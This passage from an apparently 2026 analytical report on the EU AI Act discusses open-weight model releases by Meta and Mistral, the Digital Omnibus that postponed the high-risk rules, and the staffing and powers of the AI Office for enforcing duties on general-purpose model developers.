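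An expert whom Morrison interviewed drew the opposite conclusion, that open source does not fit with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. A less sweeping version of this argument is that developers should take more care before a release that nobody can undo, since they cannot correct mistakes afterwards.

Supporters of open models answer that openness lets people find mistakes. In *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), its second open letter, LAION compared open models to the Linux operating system, whose flaws a worldwide community can quickly find and repair. The July paper gives the example of Lensa, an app that turns personal photos into illustrations and that produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, so a journalist could search the data and find images that encouraged this.

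That case supports publishing the training data at least as much as publishing the weights, and Article 53(2) does not require developers to publish their data to qualify for the exemption. The comparison with Linux is also limited, because people install Linux security updates to protect themselves, whereas someone who misuses a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Outside scrutiny is therefore much better at finding a dangerous ability than at removing it from copies already in circulation.

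Developers can still test a model and train safeguards into it before release, and Meta and Mistral took such steps in 2026. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and wrote that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Before publishing the weights of its latest large model, Mistral offered the model through its own servers for about three weeks so that developers, security experts and government authorities could test it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough either effort was, but both companies accepted that an open release needs checks beforehand.

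### Why Europeans could not use Llama 4

Meta carried out its 2024 threat when it released the multimodal Llama 4 models in April 2025. The licence excluded European companies and individuals, the Dutch news site IO+ reported. The exclusion covered Scout, which could run on a single Nvidia chip, and the larger Maverick.

Privacy law seems to have been a bigger reason for the exclusion than the AI Act. The only obstacle that Zuckerberg and Ek described in detail was the dispute about training on Facebook and Instagram posts. The exclusion applied to multimodal models, but the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models are no heavier for models that can read images. The timing also makes the Act a less likely reason, because no duty for model developers applied until August 2025, and models already on the market by then had two more years to comply.

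The AI Act may still have contributed to Meta's decision. The code of practice was unfinished in April 2025, so Meta could not know what the AI Office would expect, and the complaint about regulating theoretical harms fits the AI Act better than the GDPR. Companies seldom publish the legal advice behind such decisions.

Meta's later releases are better evidence. According to its training summary, Meta placed the first Muse Spark, a multimodal model, on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the day it introduced the model. The duties in Chapter V had applied for eight months by then, and Meta complied with at least one of them by publishing the summary, even though it had refused to sign the code. This first version was closed, so it shows only that Meta could offer a multimodal model in Europe from its own servers. Muse Spark Open is also multimodal, but its weights are available on Hugging Face.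 Meta's announcement mentions no exclusion for Europe, and the companies hosting the model include the Dutch firm Nebius.

The claim that companies would withhold open models from Europe was partly right. One important company withheld some models for a time, blaming European regulation, though the AI Act's duties for model developers were probably not the main reason. By late 2026, after those duties had become enforceable, the company was publishing a stronger multimodal model.

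### Meta's move towards closed models

Meta had built its reputation in AI on open weights since it launched the Llama family in February 2023. The record of the Muse models is mixed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Glimmer, a small model trained on the output of Muse Spark | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at release |
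| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

When Meta published Muse Spark Open, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing safety and the models' capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). About five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

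Constantin writes that the AI Act's exemption is built around this split between a weaker open model and a stronger closed one. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) also presents the release as a way to use the exemption. The split matches the law, but that is weak evidence about Meta's motive. The exemption would save Meta two sets of documents, which a company of its size can easily write, and the licence for Muse Spark Open may not qualify for it.

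The model may also be too large for the exemption. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training would have passed the threshold for systemic risk at about 40 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 each trained on about 15 trillion in 2024. Meta has not given the total for Muse Spark Open, and any further training before release would also count toward the threshold.

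If the Act had pushed Meta towards closed models, Meta would probably have closed them only in Europe, as it effectively did with Llama 4, but Muse Wonder is closed everywhere. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that closing a model with systemic risk does not free its developer from any duty, because the exemption for open models does not cover such models. The Act could still have had some influence, since a company that finds it hard to comply with Article 55 for published weights might choose one policy for the whole world, but Meta has said nothing to support this.

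Meta had other reasons to keep some models closed. Muse Wonder will power the paid tier of its Muse agent, and Meta cannot charge as easily for a model that anyone can download. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that investors wanted to see that it could compete. In an essay on open models that August, Zuckerberg wanted American hurdles removed, whereas in 2024 he had complained about Europe. He worried about competition from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

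### Whether European developers fell behind

LAION's bleakest prediction was that Europe would lose the ability to build its own open models. The best evidence against it is Mistral's latest release, Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that the French company presented on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The training covered more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. The weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

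Those figures allow a rough estimate of the training computation. A chip of that generation can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Over two months, 4,000 of them could perform at most about 5 × 10^25:

4,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^25

No training run reaches the maximum, but Mistral needed only a fifth of it to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and large runs usually reach a larger share. The open-source exemption therefore probably doesn't cover the model. If so, a European company published the weights of a model subject to all the duties in Article 55 almost three months after the AI Office gained the power to fine the company. Mistral has signed the code of practice and has money and lawyers, so its release is little evidence that a university group could do the same, but a university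 group is very unlikely to train a model of that size.

European developers nonetheless do not lead. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Large 4 as a challenger to the Chinese models, although Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable *US* open-weight model, which is also a modest claim for a company of its size.

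The AI Act is a poor explanation for the Chinese lead, because American developers are behind too. The Act applies according to where a company sells its model, so DeepSeek and Alibaba formally have the same duties in Europe as Mistral. But the burden may be uneven in practice. Mistral cannot avoid its home market, while the AI Office would find it harder to enforce the rules against a Chinese developer that has signed nothing and has no office in the EU. If the Office supervised only the companies it could easily reach, the Act would put European developers at a disadvantage, much as LAION feared.

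The Act has not kept Chinese open models out of Europe. Europeans can download the weights from the same public websites as everyone else. In October 2026 Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence, a view Alibaba has an obvious interest in promoting. LAION had warned of dependence on foreign companies with proprietary models. A downloaded model leaves a European company less dependent, because the developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot switch off the copy on the company's server.

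Money probably matters more than regulation here. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Zuckerberg has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Meta also paid $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit Wang. The prediction that the Act would make it impossible to develop open foundation models in Europe was wrong, but the milder claim that it would make European developers fall behind is still open, because nobody can know whether Mistral would have raised more money or trained a larger model without the Act.

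## Calls to pause the Act and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. Robin Rombach, who had supported LAION's letter in 2023 and ran Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, signed it too. The campaign behind the letter made the Act's supporters fear that the EU would delay the law or roll it back, as many of its opponents wanted. A year later the EU postponed part of the Act, but not its rules for frontier models.

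### Letters for and against a pause

The first complaints came from members of the European Parliament who thought the Commission was already giving way. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the code of practice. They objected that the drafters had treated as "entirely voluntary" some duties that the Act makes compulsory, such as testing whether a model could enable discrimination or disinformation on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported that they also suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration, which considered the Act anti-American.

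Companies complained that the Act was too strict and too hurried. Around the end of June, the heads of more than 30 start-ups called it a "rushed ticking time bomb" and criticised its unclear rules for general-purpose models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A bigger letter, "Stop the Clock", followed within days, organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 110 organisations led by the American investment firm General Catalyst. The first version had 46 signatories, according to The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, and the number later grew to almost 60.

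The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before the main obligations took effect. They wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, which were a month away. They said the pause would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules further. Companies might therefore face different rules when the pause ended.

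The companies' main argument for pausing the model rules was that the code of practice had not yet come out. That was a fair complaint in early July, but the code came out within days, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs later signed it. Most of the other companies that called for a pause, such as Airbus, Carrefour and Mercedes-Benz, buy AI or build it into their products, so the high-risk rules mattered more to them.

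Alphabet and Meta were also among the firms that urged the Commission to delay the Act by years, according to *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters story published by Citizen Digital. More than 50 civil society groups, experts and academics opposed a delay, signing Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) on 9 July. They warned that pausing the Act would undermine accountability and protections for fundamental rights.

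### "No stop the clock"

On 4 July 2025 a journalist asked the Commission when it would decide on a pause. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. He explained that the deadlines were in a legal text that the Parliament and the Council had adopted and that the Commission had to enforce.

The reason was correct, since the Commission cannot suspend a date in an EU law. It can, however, propose that the Parliament and the Council change one. In the same answer, recorded in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier mentioned a "simplification omnibus" planned for later that year.

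Another journalist then asked about Virkkunen's interview with Politico that week. According to the journalist, she had said that the Act's technical standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would then decide whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist added that the standards were not expected before summer 2026. Regnier would not give a date and said they would be ready "when they will be ready".

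Virkkunen's remarks were a much better guide to what happened than her spokesperson's denial. If the standards arrived in summer 2026 and companies then had a year, the high-risk rules would start in summer 2027, a year later than planned. The EU eventually chose December 2027 for most of them. As a forecast, the denial was wrong about the high-risk rules but right about the model rules.

### Draghi and Washington

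Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025 to mark a year since the publication of his influential report on Europe's competitiveness. He asked for less than the companies had, although the title of Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* suggests he wanted to stop the whole law.

In a speech (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025), Draghi said that the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the code of practice had clarified who was responsible for what. He wanted to pause only the next stage, for high-risk systems, until the EU better understood its drawbacks.

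Draghi also wanted enforcement to be based on assessing models after release, by their real-world capabilities. Taken literally, this would change the rules for frontier models more than a delay would, because the code requires developers to assess a model before they release it. The Commission did not propose this change.

The US government had been pressing for changes since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation that February. On 7 November the Financial Times reported that the Commission was planning to pause parts of the Act under pressure from large technology companies and Washington. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act (Reuters, 2025, *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which was based on a draft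 document and an interview (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*).

The Commission had earlier denied that it was considering a delay, but it now confirmed that "a reflection" was "still ongoing", according to Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025). A spokesperson added that the EU remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives", TechInformed reported.

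The official's remark is good evidence that the two governments discussed the Act, but it does not show what the US gained from the talks. American companies develop most of the models with systemic risk, so a deal to please the US government would probably have eased the rules for those models. The EU instead postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which matter a great deal to European manufacturers, banks and employers. American software firms also sell such systems, so they benefited too, but the result is closer to what Draghi and European industry had asked for.

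### The proposal of November 2025

In EU usage, an omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The Commission had put forward ten omnibus packages by June 2026, on subjects from farming to defence, according to the Council's press release on the AI amendments. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a parliamentary briefing, shows that the Commission had already planned a digital package in its 2025 work programme. The companies' letter therefore did not cause the omnibus, though it may have influenced what the Commission put in it.

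The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and twelve months for AI inside regulated products. The rules would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

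The proposal went beyond dates. The Commission also wanted to:

- replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a task for governments to promote such knowledge;
- stop requiring companies to register a system in the EU database if they had concluded that it did only a narrow or procedural task and was therefore not high-risk;
- give companies with generative AI already on the market six more months to mark its output as AI-generated;
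- extend the lighter rules for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

The Commission did not assess the impact of these changes separately, because it considered them "technical in nature". Its own estimates make it hard to accept that all of them were. It expected savings of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, just over half of it from dropping the duty on staff knowledge, a change that had nothing to do with missing standards. Changing the dates for high-risk systems would save between €68 million and €204 million.

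### The missing standards

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a company follows such a standard, authorities start by assuming that it complies (the "presumption of conformity"). Without a standard, the company has to work out what counts as adequate data quality in a hiring tool, for example, and then persuade an authority that it was right.

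The problem is worse for some products. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer can do this only if standards or equivalent specifications also cover the AI requirements. Until these exist, it needs an outside assessor, and member states had also been slow to approve assessors.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, seven months before the Parliament and the Council agreed on the law. CEN and CENELEC missed both of their 2025 deadlines and had finished only one standard by late October 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, that standard covers how providers should manage quality.

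In the preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators said they postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities were late. They argued that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The dates support them, since no harmonised standard for the Act existed on the day the rules were supposed to start.

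Besides late standards, the legislators cited delays to common specifications and guidance. The Commission writes both, and the Act lets it adopt common specifications when standards are missing. Companies were therefore given more time partly because the Commission itself was late.

None of this applied to general-purpose models, for which the Commission relied on the code of practice instead of standards. Most of the main developers had signed the code months before the Commission's proposal. The duties had also applied since August 2025, so delaying them would have meant suspending rules already in force, which would have been harder to defend than postponing rules that did not yet apply.

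### How the proposal became law

Stieffatre, in *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*, described general unease among the member states' governments about the Commission's text and a Council moving towards a stricter version. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own later that month, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

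Both rejected making the start date depend on the standards. They chose fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These were the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed, and the ones CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for. Fixed dates gave companies certainty about when the delay would end. They also took the decision away from the Commission, which would need another law to postpone the rules again.

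Negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed about AI inside regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They agreed on 7 May, after nine hours of talks in their third trilogue. The deal included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* linked the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by xAI.

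The Parliament gave the law its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release. Only a few more members voted against the law than in March, but far more abstained. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old high-risk rules would have started to apply. One timeline by the European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the regulation lists the votes of 16 and 29 June.

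The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The approaching deadline probably helped, because if the talks had failed, companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules from 2 August without standards, and few governments wanted that.

### Before and after

| | Act of 2024 | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
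| High-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for newer systems | From 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
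| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own model | AI Office, with an unclear role for national authorities | AI Office alone, with exceptions |

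The delay for high-risk systems is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, but some effects will last longer because the Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the start date also moved this cut-off, so a company that launches a hiring tool in the autumn of 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements if it leaves the design largely unchanged. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, as the original Act already required.

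Machinery manufacturers got a more permanent change. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people.

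The new bans made the Act stricter. They cover systems built to produce the forbidden images. They also cover systems that foreseeably produce them without much technical effort, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The bans can therefore cover a general image generator whose developer never intended such use. Under the preamble, what the developer of an open-weight system must do to correct misuse depends partly on how it released the system.

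The largest change for frontier developers is who supervises their products. The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, and it is now the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. For example, it would supervise both an OpenAI model and a chatbot that OpenAI builds on it, while a national authority would supervise a hiring tool that another firm builds on the same model. The Office is also the only supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and AI used by police, border agencies, financial institutions and courts.

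CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the powers that come with this role, including inspections on company premises, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalties. The legislators also required in the Act that the Office have adequate resources, but left the amount to the budget.

The legislators did make one small change to the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, so the change made little difference to the signatories.

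### Critics who wanted less change and critics who wanted more

Rights groups saw the Omnibus as deregulation. In its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) for organisations of people with disabilities, the European Disability Forum said the changes weakened human rights protections and put companies' interests first. It also pointed to pressure from technology companies and diplomats. The European consumer organisation BEUC said the Commission's proposals went far beyond "targeted modification".

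These critics' objections apply more to the proposal than to the final law, because the Parliament and the Council accepted several of them. According to the law firm Cooley, companies still have to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, though with less information. The legislators also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect bias only when strictly necessary. They kept a weaker version of the duty concerning staff knowledge of AI.

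The critics failed to stop the delay, which harms the people the rules are meant to protect. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 will not have the safeguards that the 2024 Act promised for that year. She can still rely on laws against discrimination, but she will find it harder to prove her case if the company never had to document or test its system. Defenders of the delay can answer that rules without standards might have protected her badly anyway. Nobody can test that claim, but it is weaker for requirements that a company could meet without a standard, such as keeping records.

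Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much and places too many demands on high-risk systems, criticised the law from the other side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only gained time.

This is mostly right about the listed uses. A company that sells hiring software will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. It is less accurate for manufacturers, since most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to the machinery industry. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, and can then lift the overlapping requirements in the AI Act, so it is not yet clear how much will be removed.

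Both criticisms can be true, because a delay can harm people who need protection now without helping companies that find the rules too heavy. The EU will face the second complaint again if the remaining standards are not ready by the end of 2027.

### High-risk rules late, model rules on time

The forecast of a delay was correct for high-risk systems. The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for regulated products. BEUC's Oliveira Da Silva said in 2023 that they might push for more time, and they did. For the listed uses, they got three years and four months from the Act's entry into force, longer than the two to three years he had mentioned. The forecast of a rollback was partly correct, because the legislators loosened some of the high-risk rules but left most of the requirements in place.

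The forecast of a delay was wrong for frontier models. The duties and the power to fine both began on the dates set in 2024. The "Stop the Clock" signatories had explicitly asked for a pause in these rules, but the Commission never proposed one.

The forecast that the EU would weaken the duties on frontier models had also not come true by December 2026, although the EU may still weaken them. The Commission has described the digital package as the first step in simplifying its digital laws. The second is a "fitness check" of how all these laws work together, on which it consulted the public until March 2026. Any change to the duties would need a new proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the Council.

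## Whether the AI Office would enforce the rules

Many people who wanted strict rules doubted that the AI Office would use the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. They expected it to have too few staff, no reliable access to the models and too little political backing to act against the largest AI companies.

### Reasons to expect a paper tiger

Axel Voss, who had rejected the three governments' plan for self-regulation in 2023, complained a year later that the Commission was not preparing to enforce the law that the Parliament had defended. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted about 85 people in the AI Office, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. Britain's AI Safety Institute already had more than 150 people, although it had no law to implement. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Henna Virkkunen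 had promised a team of that size for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written around September 2025, explained why the Office grew slowly. The Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, said the pay would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applicants also had to be EU citizens, whereas the British institute could hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts.

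The Office had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff left for that institute in 2025. The Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission announced in the summer of 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had taken the job. The Office did recruit 27 technology specialists, and its safety unit hired from the University of Oxford, Google and the British institute.

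According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the think tank Pour Demain found both the Office's planned staff and its budget inadequate for the work ahead. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Campaigners also worried about pressure from Washington. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. Most developers of the most capable models are American, so a fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response. But the Google fine is evidence against the prediction, because the Commission went ahead with it after more than a year of American complaints about EU digital rules.

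Chloé Touzet, whose organisation SaferAI had urged the Commission to use its new powers, wanted the Office to spend its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also warned it not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

### Asking for access as a favour

In the months before August 2026, the Commission could test a frontier model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had not yet decided whether the access would go to the AI Office, the Commission department that includes it, or the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. When a journalist asked how the Commission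 would keep such access out of the wrong hands, Regnier gave no specifics.

The Commission had less success with Anthropic. It held four or five meetings with the company about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had set off that year's debate about AI and cybersecurity, but did not get access. Anthropic had limited the model to selected technology partners and security companies, and the British institute was the only public body that had tested it directly. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

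Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, so the offer did not settle whether the AI Office could test the model for itself.

For months, the EU failed to get the access to Mythos that a British body without legal powers already had, which supports the sceptics' point about dependence. It is weaker evidence about what would happen later, because the Office could not compel anyone until August. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the powers began. Virkkunen told the Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, for access would then "become mandatory".

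### From a request to a recall

Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models, and each goes further than the one before.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Whenever it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access through a programming interface or to the source code | When the information is insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk |
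| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Impose a fine | When a company has broken its duties or refused to cooperate with the steps above |

The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for documents, even if no one has evaluated its model yet. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing information or access as for breaking the duties themselves. Christoph gives a lower maximum for such refusals, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but that cap comes from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and to bodies that certify products.

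The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it asks for access or orders changes. If the company then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct to end an investigation without a formal finding against them. A case could therefore change how a company tests its models without leading to a fine.

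Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. The company can then challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

The maximum fine is whichever is larger:

3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million

The two possible maximums, €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a turnover of just over $400 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $12 billion. A developer with a turnover of €50 million would face the fixed maximum, which is 30 per cent of its turnover. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate, so it would be very unlikely to fine the smaller company that much.

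Large companies rarely pay the maximum either. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, but Google's €890 million fine was roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of Alphabet's turnover. A fine on that scale under the AI Act would matter little to a company that spends many billions a year on computing. An order to restrict or withdraw a model could cost the company far more, because it would immediately lose European customers to competitors.

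The Act's maximum fine is lower than the 6 per cent in the Digital Services Act and the 4 per cent in the GDPR. The Act's advantage over the GDPR is that the Commission imposes the fines itself. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and Christoph notes that some have drawn criticism for having too few resources and applying the rules inconsistently.

### How many people enforce the rules

In reports from the summer of 2026, the number of people enforcing the rules ranges from 35 to 72, mostly because speakers counted different units of the AI Office.

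A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Those two units total 72, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for them. Touzet's figure of about 35 fits only one of the two. The 36 in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, also covers only one, the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen had told the Parliament in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The small gaps between 36, 38 and "more than 40" may come from different dates or different ways of counting temporary staff.

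The safety unit deals with how frontier developers manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, while the compliance unit works on the Act more broadly. About 38 is therefore the better figure for judging whether anyone can check OpenAI's or Google's risk assessments, and 72 is the better one for judging enforcement of the Act as a whole.

A second figure of 38 refers to the additional employees the Commission proposed for its new enforcement tasks. Funding for them depends on the EU's 2027 budget, but *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as a team the EU was already adding. Politis reported more carefully that the Commission had advertised contract posts and expected about 40 to become available during 2027.

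| | Whole AI Office | Enforcing the Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Unknown |
| July 2026 | 145 | 72 |
| During 2027, if the budget allows | About 183 | About 110 |
| Voss's target for the end of 2025 | | More than 200 |
| Pour Demain's target for 2030 | | At least 160, for general-purpose models alone |

The number of people working on enforcement more than doubled in 19 months, which is faster than the most pessimistic accounts of EU hiring would suggest. But seven months after Voss's deadline, it was still barely a third of what he had asked for. The Office also fell short of its own September 2025 plan to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. It had only 145 the following July.

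Pour Demain's target looks reachable by 2030 if the Office gets the 2027 posts, since it would then need about 50 more people in three years. But many of the 110 would have other work. The Omnibus also put the Office in charge of AI systems that companies build on their own models. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people for this work and for a testing scheme for new products, but the later proposal was for 38.

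Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage. The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent members, and the Office can appoint experts from it to carry out evaluations. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, and Christoph warned that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

### The first requests

The European Commission did not sound eager to use its new powers. It wrote that, "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because its compliance dialogues with developers would continue and remain its "first tool of choice". It would turn to formal powers where dialogue was not enough. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the AI Office to begin with problems common to all developers, such as safety and security.

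In May, Christoph had suggested how to judge the Office's first move. If it sent requests to every signatory of the code of practice, it would establish routine supervision and find gaps early. If it waited for a particular failure, companies would learn that it only reacts to trouble.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. It asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). No list of the code's full signatories has had more than 28 names, so the Office must also have questioned companies that had not signed all of it. This was close to the routine supervision that Christoph had recommended, but somewhat broader.

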